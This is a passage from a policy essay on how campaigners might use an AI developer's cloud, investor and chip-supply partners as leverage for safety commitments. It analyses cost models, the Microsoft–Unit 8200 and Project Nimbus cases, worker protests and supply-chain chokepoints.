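The loss from a compute supplier's refusal has to be estimated separately. Amazon's contract is worth at least $11 billion a year on average, or about $0.9 billion a month. According to Kahn, Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, so this capacity might support $1.8 billion of revenue a month. With the same guesses of one half and three months, Anthropic would lose about $2.75 billion if Amazon refused to supply compute, compared with half a billion if Amazon only stopped reselling Claude. Using an average is crude because much of the capacity goes to training future models and earns nothing yet.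 Losing that part would hurt Anthropic later, by delaying a model.

### When a partner is a chokepoint

The figure in the last row of the sales table is so low because Google and Microsoft would still sell Claude. How much business a developer can reroute depends on who else will deal with it, and political scientists have a theory about when no one will.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where everyone else already is. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send one another payment instructions. About 500 firms used it in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions did, and a bank could hardly do international business without it. A government that controls such a hub can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon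 effect").

To achieve either effect, the government needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. In their account, the United States had both for bank messaging, as long as its allies agreed. For internet traffic, it could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or close alliance must hold a near monopoly, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and whoever cuts them off must suffer little in return. Face masks failed the second test. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shortages followed when China restricted exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output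 of N95 masks.

By these tests, leverage over AI developers should be greatest near the chip end of the supply chain. Fishman estimates that Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have over 70% of the cloud market, so no single cloud provider is close to a monopoly. Even Nvidia is less of a chokepoint for Anthropic than its market share suggests, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. TSMC comes closest to being a chokepoint, because it manufactures chips for nearly all of these companies.

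The theory fits partner campaigns badly in one important way, because it is about governments, which can give orders to the companies in their territory. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses a broader definition in which any "actor" could exploit its position in a network, and that would include a chipmaker. But campaigners don't control a hub, so a chokepoint is useful to them only if they can persuade the company that controls it.

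Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodity markets, where many suppliers sell much the same thing. Renting out Nvidia chips is beginning to resemble such a market, since SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda all do it for Anthropic. These suppliers have leverage now because computing capacity is scarce, and a developer may struggle to replace even a small one. If the industry overbuilds, they will have almost no leverage, so an estimate made in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028.

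### Whether the partner would act

A partner should act when its campaign cost is higher than its concession cost. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, build a formal model on this comparison. In it, activists announce a demand, a reward for accepting it (praise, for instance, or a credible promise to leave the company alone) and a harm for refusing. The company gives in if:

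profit after conceding + reward ≥ current profit − harm

The concession cost is the difference between the two profits, and the harm is the campaign cost. The company gives in when the harm plus the reward is at least as large as the concession cost. Either way it ends up worse off than if the activists had left it alone, which is why Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion.

The paper predicts that activists will raise their demand until the company only just prefers to accept it. They will target companies that are easy to harm and likely to give in, and threaten them with greater harm, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In the paper's worked example, a company with an 80% chance of yielding is threatened with four times as much harm as one with a 50% chance. The paper also predicts that most campaigns will be negative, because few customers change what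 they buy when an activist group praises a company.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from the Rainforest Action Network's (RAN) campaign to stop logging in old-growth forests. The timber companies had no consumer brands to damage, so RAN targeted their customers. Home Depot agreed to phase out old-growth wood, and Lowe's agreed before RAN had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, a timber company facing the loss of those buyers, then agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests. The case shows that a campaign aimed at a producer's partners can win a concession from the producer, but it was chosen to illustrate a theory, so it can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

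The AI industry differs from the timber trade in ways that matter to the model. Home Depot could sell other wood to the same customers, but a cloud provider that drops Claude loses a product its customers ask for by name. RAN worked by damaging brands, which might work on Amazon or Apple but would affect Broadcom much less. The model also ends when the target gives in, while in a partner campaign the developer still has to respond, and it may prefer to find another partner.

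The political scientist Joseph Luders used a similar pair of costs to explain the successes and failures of the American civil rights movement. His "disruption costs" are what a movement inflicts on its target, which makes them the equivalent of campaign costs here. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters*, summarise the four responses he predicts:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
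|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | The target goes along with local custom | The target resists firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | The target gives in | The target wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Luders argues in *The Calculus of Compromise* (2010) that most white southerners preferred segregation but few gained much from it. Most therefore had little to lose by conceding, and organised resistance was weaker than public opinion would have suggested. This suggests that campaigners should estimate what a partner would lose by conceding and give less weight to how strongly its executives object.

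For a cloud provider under heavy pressure over a major developer, both costs would be high, so according to the table, the company would waver. It might announce a review or publish some principles while leaving the contract unchanged. Campaigners can prepare for this by deciding beforehand what they would count as a real concession.

Turner and De Fazio also found a politician who did not behave as the table predicts. William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister in 1968, faced high costs whether he resisted the civil rights movement or gave in to it, so he should have wavered. But he resisted throughout, even after losing his cabinet post. They conclude that the theory also needs to account for ideology and emotion. A defender of Luders could answer that Craig gained politically from resisting, since he went on to lead a loyalist movement, and Luders (2010), in *Conclusion*, does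 say that the measure of damage depends on the target. But if anything a target values can count as a cost, the theory can explain every outcome afterwards and is much less useful for predicting one.

The difficulty is serious in AI, where some executives believe that they are building the most important technology in history and that a few months' delay could lose them the market. They therefore see more to lose in conceding, but also more to lose in any disruption, so it's hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

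At least some of Amazon's costs can be estimated. If Amazon ended its contract with Anthropic and needed three months to rent the same machines to somebody else, it would lose about $2.75 billion in rent, plus any damages it owed for leaving early. It could lose more on its 14.7% stake in Anthropic, which is worth about $290 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic passed on its first day of trading. At that valuation, each 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $2.9 billion on paper, which is more than Anthropic loses in the starting case above.

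RAN, by comparison, expected a campaign to cost $1 million a year for three to five years. A campaign on that budget might embarrass Amazon, take up its managers' time and upset its staff, but it is very unlikely to cost Amazon billions of dollars. Halving or doubling any of the assumptions doesn't change this conclusion, but changing the demand does. Amazon might need little more than some lawyers' time to meet a request that doesn't affect the contract or the share price.

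### Five things a campaign can ask for

| Demand | Who can verify it | What it costs the partner |
|---|---|---|
| End the tie | Anyone, if a product disappears from a marketplace. Investors, if a large stake disappears from the accounts | The business, part of the value of any stake, perhaps damages |
| Attach conditions to a contract or investment | Only the two parties, unless they publish the clause or let an auditor read it | Negotiating time, perhaps a worse price or a lost deal |
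| Enforce the partner's own published rules | Anyone can read the rule, but often only the partner can see the conduct | Staff time, and the customer's business if it refuses to comply |
| Use votes or board rights | Shareholders, where the company or investor publishes votes. Nobody outside, for board discussions | Little money, some goodwill with the developer |
| Disclose facts about the tie | Anyone can see whether a report appears, but only an auditor can check that it is complete | Staff time, and information that competitors could use |

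Ending the tie is the clearest demand and the hardest to fake, but it is also the most expensive, and a partner can do it only once. Fishman argues that a government using sanctions to deter an opponent should build up the opponent's dependence and hold its leverage in reserve, while one trying to weaken an opponent should use its leverage immediately. Similarly, campaigners who want a developer to behave differently need the partner to stay and make a credible threat, while those who want the developer to have less computing power need the partner to leave. A coalition that includes both groups should agree on which goal it is pursuing before it writes its demands.

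Fishman also warns governments against tightening sanctions in small steps, because the target uses the time to find other suppliers. Animal-welfare and environmental campaigners, however, have often done well by starting small and asking for more later. Fishman's warning probably matters most for demands to cut off supply. A developer can sign with another cloud while the campaign builds up, but it can't prepare that way for a rule that every cloud applies.

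Asking a partner to set conditions keeps it involved and lets campaigners specify the exact safety measure they want. Timing matters because a partner has the most influence before it signs. It is therefore late to campaign for changes to Anthropic's long contracts with Amazon and Google, but SpaceX will be able to renegotiate once its right to leave at short notice begins in early 2027. Investors already impose conditions on things that matter to them, such as the performance targets attached to Google's further investment in Anthropic.

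A vague condition achieves nothing. Campaigners who ask for a clause requiring "independent audits" have to specify the auditor, the models to be examined, the tests to be used and what happens if a model fails. If the industry has no accepted standard, campaigners have to propose one, and the partner's lawyers will find its weak points.

Asking a partner to follow its own rules can work quickly. When RAN approached Kinko's, the copy-shop chain, Kinko's decided that the demands matched its environmental policies and soon promised to stop buying old-growth products. Microsoft relied on its terms of service in 2025 when it cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The 2026 letters asking Apple and Google to remove xAI's Grok from their app stores also cited the stores' rules. However, these rules mostly cover how people use a product. A cloud provider's acceptable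 use policy may not cover how a developer tests a new model before release, and a partner can always rewrite an inconvenient rule.

An investor may have no votes or board rights, so a campaigner should read the terms of its shares before deciding what to ask for. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, carry no votes, so a campaign asking either company to vote for a safety policy there would be wasted. Asking it to raise the matter privately might still make sense.

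Disclosure uses the panopticon effect. A cloud provider knows a good deal about when and how heavily a developer uses its machines, and it may be able to report some of this even if it could never afford to turn the developer away. Confidentiality clauses are the main obstacle. Disclosure gives campaigners better numbers for the leverage formula, and a partner would struggle to justify keeping its safety terms secret, though disclosure alone doesn't make a model safer.

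For most groups, the best opening demand is one that the partner's published rules already support. If no rule covers the conduct, the next best demand is for a condition in a contract that the partner has yet to sign. Demanding that the partner cut ties with the developer makes sense mainly when the partner earns little from the developer, or when the campaign's real aim is publicity.

### Whether pressure helps a less careful rival

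All of this assumes that hurting a developer makes AI development safer. Critics of partner campaigns doubt this. They argue that the pressure falls on whichever developer depends most on outside partners, and that the business it loses goes to a competitor that may be less careful.

A campaign aimed at cloud providers can put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic but has little effect on Google, which has its own cloud. This is true regardless of how the three companies compare on safety.

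In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists prefer targets that are likely to give in, which is a further reason for concern. When RAN chose a car company for its climate campaign, it picked Ford over General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had a single prominent brand and a chairman with a reputation as an environmentalist. But it had the worst average fuel economy of the American carmakers and had just abandoned a promise to improve it. Because a company that seems sympathetic may still be careless, AI campaigners would have to compare what developers do as well as what they say.

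Companies notice which of them get targeted, and in the model, a company that would normally give in can gain by acting tough, for example by fighting shareholder resolutions and lawsuits, so that activists target other companies. The paper derives this from the model and doesn't measure how often it happens. Campaigns might therefore make cooperative AI companies less cooperative.

The second half of the argument depends on the market. While computing capacity is scarce, a developer's competitors could gain in two ways from a partner's refusal to supply it. If Amazon dropped Anthropic, some of Anthropic's customers would switch to other models, and Amazon could rent the freed machines to the next developer waiting for capacity, quite possibly OpenAI, which already has a contract with Amazon. The objection is therefore strong against a demand to cut off a single developer, but much weaker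 against a demand for disclosure, which would move little business.

Campaigners can reply that a demand need not single anyone out. They could ask Amazon and Microsoft to put the same safety clause into every new contract with a developer, which would cover both Anthropic and OpenAI. They could also target one partner after another. In RAN's campaign against banks that financed destructive projects, Citigroup held out for three years, Bank of America gave in immediately and JP Morgan Chase gave in after a year. Once Citigroup had conceded, it had an interest in its competitors doing the same, and RAN accepted its chief executive's offer to call the other two banks and urge them to change. Citigroup and three other banks also developed the Equator Principles, rules for financing projects in ecologically sensitive areas.

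The model offers some support for this reply. If two similar companies each try to avoid being the next target, both improve their practices before any campaign begins. Baron and Diermeier write that this competition pushes each company further than a campaign would have demanded, but their formulas don't support this. A company will volunteer only as much as avoiding the harm is worth to it, while a campaign can demand more by also promising a reward. The total improvement can still be larger, since two companies change instead of one.

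An industry-wide demand also has limits, because the industry can respond by writing its own standard and setting it low. The forest companies responded to activists by founding a sustainability scheme, which over 90% of their trade association's members joined. Baron and Diermeier explain such schemes as a way for companies to avoid being drawn into a race to the top.

Campaigns can also be too slow for AI. Citigroup resisted for three years, whereas the maximum value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX more than doubled in about five months. The first partner to concede is also at a disadvantage until the others follow. Campaigners can reduce that disadvantage by asking for a clause that takes effect only when several partners have adopted it, although competition law may restrict what rival suppliers can agree.

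Coverage is the hardest limit to overcome, because the companies that could bind the most developers are often the ones campaigners can pressure least. A clause in Amazon's contracts does not bind Google's own AI teams, and Google could impose safety terms on Anthropic while exempting Gemini. A condition set by TSMC would reach almost every developer, but TSMC sells nothing to the public, so it would be very hard for a campaign to embarrass.

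Before starting, a planner can check for this problem by identifying the developer most likely to pick up the lost business, comparing its safety practices with the target's, and checking whether the demand would apply to it too. If that developer is less careful and the demand would not apply to it, the campaign should ask for something else.

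## Cloud providers and their staff

A cloud provider supplies computing capacity, resells models through its marketplace, often owns shares in developers, and sets the terms on which customers may use its machines. Campaigners could target any of these roles.

In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of Claude. The label restricts the use of a supplier in defence contracting, so each cloud provider had to decide whether it could keep selling Claude to other customers. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* relays a CNBC report that all three kept selling it outside defence work. Microsoft did so after its lawyers reviewed the designation. Cloud sales bring in about half of Anthropic's revenue, and more cautious legal advice could have interrupted some of them.

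A cloud provider may hesitate to use this power because it has long contracts, would lose the developer's fees and could reduce the value of its own shares in the developer. It also sees little of what its customers do, since its privacy commitments generally stop it from opening their files.

Cloud providers can act against powerful customers. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to part of the Israeli military, and Lawfare took this as evidence that private companies now have "kill switches" over state surveillance programmes. Employees who had campaigned against Microsoft's Israeli contracts claimed the decision as a victory.

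### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign led by Microsoft workers who want the company to end all its ties to the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) By May 2024 the group was protesting outside Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. It also circulated petitions and disrupted company events.

On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from employees and the public. After an internal review, further investigation by an outside firm and interviews with dozens of employees, the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or had broken the terms of service. But Microsoft added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, so the finding covered only part of the protesters' concerns.

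Later that month an engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at Build. In July, 60 investors with a combined $80 million in Microsoft shares asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI tools.

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on 6 August. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked company documents. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the military plan air strikes in Gaza, and several sources said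 the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data. But Microsoft's published standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the surveillance the reporters described would have breached them. On 15 August the company announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate.

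The protests escalated while the lawyers were working. Activists camped on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, near Seattle, and on 26 August a group occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Police arrested seven people there, according to LeadDev, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reports 25 arrests over eight days. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* reports that Microsoft fired four employees who had protested on its premises.

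Smith told staff on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), the investigators had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. They had worked only from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at any of the ministry's files.

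The ministry remained a customer, and Smith said that Microsoft would keep protecting Israel's cybersecurity. According to Truthout, No Azure for Apartheid called the decision "an unprecedented win for our campaign" but complained that it affected only some of the services sold to one unit.

The recordings had probably gone by then. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and says that Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. That was about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If the sources were right, the business moved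 to Amazon and the surveillance could continue.

### Why Microsoft acted

Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) calls the decision a direct concession to No Azure for Apartheid but also says that the Guardian's investigation prompted it. Smith thanked the Guardian and did not mention the protests. He said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to its customer. The Guardian reported that the decision resulted directly from its investigation, at a time when employees and investors were also pressuring the company.

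The timing suggests that the Guardian's investigation, more than the protests, prompted the decision. After a year of protest, a review had found nothing wrong. The investigation led to an outside inquiry within nine days and a cut-off within seven weeks. But the campaign may well have made Microsoft quicker to act on what the Guardian found. Smith announced the decision in a message to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject. He also had an obvious reason not to credit people who had occupied his office a month earlier.

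Some of the reporters' sources also came from Microsoft. +972 Magazine does not connect them with the protest group, so their evidence shouldn't count as the campaign's work. But it suggests that employees can influence a company by giving information to journalists as well as by protesting.

European law offers another explanation. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says Microsoft discovered that its Israeli subsidiary's activities could expose it to prosecution in Europe. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. If Microsoft shared this concern, the location of the servers mattered as much as the protests in Redmond.

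In late 2025, Microsoft added a section to its internal reporting system where employees can report, anonymously if they wish, uses of its technology that they believe violate company policy.

In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF, Amnesty International and several other organisations asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Reports then emerged that Microsoft had dismissed the head of its Israeli branch. According to JFJFP's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army’s Azure use* (2026), the company temporarily put Microsoft France in charge of the branch. EFF complained that the public was left to guess whether the dismissal was related to the investigation.

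Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the findings unchanged and commits the company to five improvements, including better human rights checks before it signs national-security contracts. The summary also confirms that the Israeli defence ministry still buys Microsoft's cloud and AI services. The Decoder points out that nobody had examined the military's data itself. No Azure for Apartheid, which had disrupted that week's Build conference, dismissed the investigation as a "sham" (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*).

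Three months later, Shehadi reported on a 2024 contract for services that Microsoft would not confirm (*Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war*, 2026).

### What carries over to AI developers

Microsoft cut off a military unit rather than an AI developer. The campaigners wanted to change what Microsoft sold and to whom, and made no demands about how anyone builds AI. The case therefore shows what can make a cloud provider act against a customer, but not whether a developer would change its behaviour in response.

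Campaigners concerned with developers can still learn from the role of the terms of service. Microsoft had already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so once the allegation was specific enough, the company only had to decide whether it was true. Its other, broader rules require customers who use its AI services to have human oversight and access controls, and prohibit uses that harm people or organisations. If a developer's model broke into another company's systems from a Microsoft data centre, a campaigner could reasonably cite those rules. This would work only if the developer's contract included them, and a customer spending tens of billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms.

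The evidence also has to be specific enough for a cloud to check. Microsoft first reviewed a general concern about Gaza and found nothing. The Guardian then named the military unit, the type of data and the country where Microsoft stored it, which lawyers could compare with the company's billing records. A cloud's lawyers have very little to investigate if the complaint is that a developer is reckless. They could investigate more if the complaint were that the developer began a particular training run in March, on the cloud's own machines, without a safeguard it had publicly promised.

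The case also suggests that campaigners could ask for less than an end to the contract. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the rules. A cloud provider could hold back new capacity from a developer until it fixed a problem, while letting the developer's existing products run. This would cost both companies less than ending the contract and would not harm businesses that rely on those products.

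The amounts of money are much less comparable. Microsoft expected Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $280 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year.

A developer would also find it harder to switch providers. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings within days, but a developer that needs thousands of scarce AI chips may have to wait months for replacements. A cloud provider could therefore do much more damage to a developer than Microsoft did to Unit 8200, but it would have far more to lose.

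### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

No Tech for Apartheid, a related campaign, has had less success with Google and Amazon. In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to build cloud infrastructure for Israel's ministries and military. Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021) announced the campaign that October and its demand that both companies end their ties with what the campaigners call Israeli apartheid.

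Protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, in April 2024. One lasted nearly ten hours, and Google fired 28 employees, according to Alba and Love (2024). The campaign said that some of the 28 had not taken part in the sit-ins, but Google told Fortune (2024) that all of them had been involved in disruption inside its buildings. The total later grew, and a complaint to the federal labour board alleges that Google fired or suspended about 50 people, according to AP's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*.

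The terms of the contract may explain why the campaign made so little progress. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported in another joint investigation, which The Wire republished, that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when Israel breaks their terms of service. They relied on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The initial term is seven years, according to *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’* in Pearls and Irritations.

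Microsoft, by comparison, said its relationship with the defence ministry was a standard commercial one under its usual terms. If both descriptions are accurate, Microsoft was free to do something that Google and Amazon had promised not to. That probably explains more of the difference in results than anything the two protest groups did. It also makes the reported plan to move Unit 8200's data to Amazon more significant, because Amazon might have no right to refuse the data if Nimbus covers it.

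Anyone who plans to invoke a cloud provider's rules against a developer should therefore first check whether the developer's contract overrides them. A developer worried about campaigns has a reason to ask for a clause like Israel's in its next contract for computing capacity. Campaigners who win a better acceptable use policy could then find that it doesn't apply to the largest customers.

### The workers' letter of February 2026

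On 27 February 2026, seven organisations of workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published their first joint statement, reproduced in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The signatories urged their employers to refuse such terms if "they or the frontier labs they invest in" signed further contracts with the Pentagon.

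Because it mentions the labs, this letter is closer to a partner campaign than either of the campaigns over Israel was. Amazon and Microsoft had invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI, so the workers were in effect asking investors and suppliers to influence what developers would agree to. But they didn't explain how a cloud provider should do that. The formal demands at the end of the letter cover only the three companies' own contracts and greater openness about work for immigration and border agencies.

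Futurism, citing Bloomberg, says that the groups represent over 700,000 workers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The letter doesn't give this number. One signatory, the Communications Workers of America, is a large union with many members at telephone companies and in other industries. The figure therefore doesn't show how many cloud employees supported the letter, or even how many people had seen it.

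Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a separate letter that week asking their executives to stand together and refuse to allow the same two uses, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports.

The companies did what the letters' signatories had asked them not to do. Google signed a deal for classified military work on 27 April, while its researchers were protesting against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Senator Warren's office (2026) lists eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI. According to DW, the Pentagon said the technology was for "lawful operational use", and the agreements did not include Anthropic.

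Google's contract says its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes legal experts who say this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. On that reading, the workers did not win even a weaker version of what they wanted.

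### Why staff pressure has weakened

Staff pressure has worked at Google before. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Employees can put pressure on a company in ways that outsiders can't. A company that loses an experienced engineer has to find another one, and during a shortage it may not be able to. Employees also know what the company is selling and to whom, often before the public does. Managers have to keep working with employees who object, which makes their objections harder to ignore than a petition from strangers.

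The 2026 protest was smaller. Nearly 600 people had signed an open letter against Google's deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000, in a company with well over 100,000 employees. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting for much of the decline, and adds that companies hope AI may replace some engineers. If she is right, threats to resign give a campaign less leverage than they did in 2018, at least outside the small group of researchers whom developers compete to hire.

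Organising inside Google also became harder. Laura Nolan says that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told Fortune that many colleagues had never heard of the 2026 deal because the company hadn't clearly told them about it. Google had also removed the weapons pledge from its published principles in February 2025, so protesters could no longer hold it to a rule an earlier protest had won.

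Competition also made it harder for Google to refuse. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual. It could also point to Anthropic, which had refused, lost its Pentagon business and received a government designation that it was fighting in court. A company with that much to lose by conceding to a petition is unlikely to be swayed by a thousand signatures.

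OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Employees and customers objected at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but staff pressure may work better when customers share the complaint.

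For a campaign aimed at a cloud provider, this suggests starting with employees who would be hard to replace, and asking for something they can verify from inside. Employees who take part risk losing their jobs. Google and Microsoft fired protesters who occupied offices, and the law protects some kinds of workplace protest much better than others. An outside group that encourages a sit-in should tell employees this before they decide.

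### Making capacity depend on safety terms

None of these campaigns asked a cloud provider to rent capacity only to developers that met safety terms. That demand would address AI safety more directly than a dispute over a military customer does, but for several reasons it is harder to win.

Existing contracts and the money at stake are two obstacles to campaigns aimed at cloud providers. Campaigners would also struggle to recruit the providers' employees. The workers who protested against Nimbus and Maven objected to uses they considered immoral, with identifiable victims. Employees have much less reason to protest about a missing safety test on a future model, and they may disagree about whether the test matters.

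Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. A cloud provider that judged whether a competitor's model was safe enough to train could delay that competitor for commercial reasons. Developers would object, and competition authorities might too.

A campaign could reduce these problems by asking for a narrow condition that applies to every developer, including the cloud's own AI teams. For example, before a cloud supplies capacity for a training run above an agreed size, the developer would have to publish its safety framework and provide a signed statement from an independent evaluator that it had followed the framework. If the developer missed a deadline, the cloud would withhold more capacity but leave existing services running.

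The cloud provider could enforce this without opening a customer's files. It already measures how much computing capacity each customer uses, and it could check that the framework and the evaluator's statement exist. It couldn't tell whether the evaluator had done a good job, so the condition's effectiveness would depend on who chose the evaluator and how much access the developer allowed. A developer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its training between several providers, unless they applied the same rule and the developer had to report its total computing use.

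## Chipmakers, data centres and power

A developer that splits its training between several clouds still depends on chips from TSMC, so it would struggle to escape a safety condition on their supply. Yet campaigners have put most of their effort into data centres, where a few hundred angry residents can stop a project within two weeks.

### The hardware chain, step by step

The table lists the main suppliers at each step. The replacement times are rough estimates of how long a developer, or the company that buys on its behalf, would need to replace a supplier while most of this equipment is scarce.

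| Step | Main suppliers | Time to replace one | Does the supplier deal with the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom | A year or more | Partly. Nvidia and AMD sell parts for home computers |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Several years | TSMC does not |
| Machines that print chips | ASML alone, for the most advanced kind | No substitute exists | No |
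| Memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | A year or more | Samsung does, through phones and televisions |
| Servers | A dozen or so, including Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro | Months | Dell does |
| Buildings | Many builders and landlords | One to three years for a new site | Only through the neighbours |
| Grid connection | Usually one local utility | Often several years | Yes, nearly every household |

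OpenAI's attempt to depend less on Nvidia shows how long it can take to change chip designers. *OpenAI pushes forward with AMD partnership* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models still run almost entirely on Nvidia chips. Thirteen months after its six-gigawatt deal with AMD, OpenAI named TensorWave as the first company that would host some of the AMD chips. TensorWave will provide 457 megawatts, less than 8% of the total. Anthropic already uses chips from four suppliers, so it could shift work between them more easily.

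Changing manufacturer takes longer still, because a chip laid out for TSMC's production process needs a new layout for anyone else's. ASML, a Dutch company, has a stronger position because it is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, but a refusal to sell them would take longer to have an effect. TSMC could keep using the machines it has, at least until those machines needed ASML's parts and engineers. The refusal would therefore mostly limit world chip production in later years.

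A builder that can't get a grid connection may install its own gas turbines, but these are also scarce. An Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* puts the wait for some large turbines at more than five years.

### Why campaigners leave the narrowest steps alone

Neither protesters nor investors appear to have run a sustained campaign to make Nvidia, TSMC or ASML use this position for AI safety. TSMC and ASML sell nothing to the public, and their technology company customers want to buy more than the two can supply. A customer that left in protest would lose its share of that supply to a competitor.

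Scarcity might also mean that TSMC would lose little by giving in to a campaign and refusing one developer, because it could sell that factory time to the next buyer. But that buyer would probably be supplying another developer, so the refusal would only move factory time from one developer to another. A condition on every order would avoid this, but TSMC would have no commercial reason to accept one.

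Samsung is an exception among chipmakers because it makes the memory that AI chips need and also sells phones to people who can buy another brand. A campaign could embarrass it, but SK Hynix and Micron would readily take over its memory orders.

Nvidia's recent troubles suggest that even severe damage to a chipmaker's reputation, beyond what most campaigns could hope to cause, need not affect supply. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal that also raised questions about foreign intelligence. AI-safety advocates had nothing to do with it. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion in market value since early October, yet its board expected customer commitments to continue without interruption.

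### Governments got there first

Governments have used this part of the supply chain far more than advocates have. In 2019, the Dutch government declined to renew a licence that ASML needed to ship one of its most advanced machines to China. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A company can turn down a petition, but it needs a licence to ship products restricted by these export controls.

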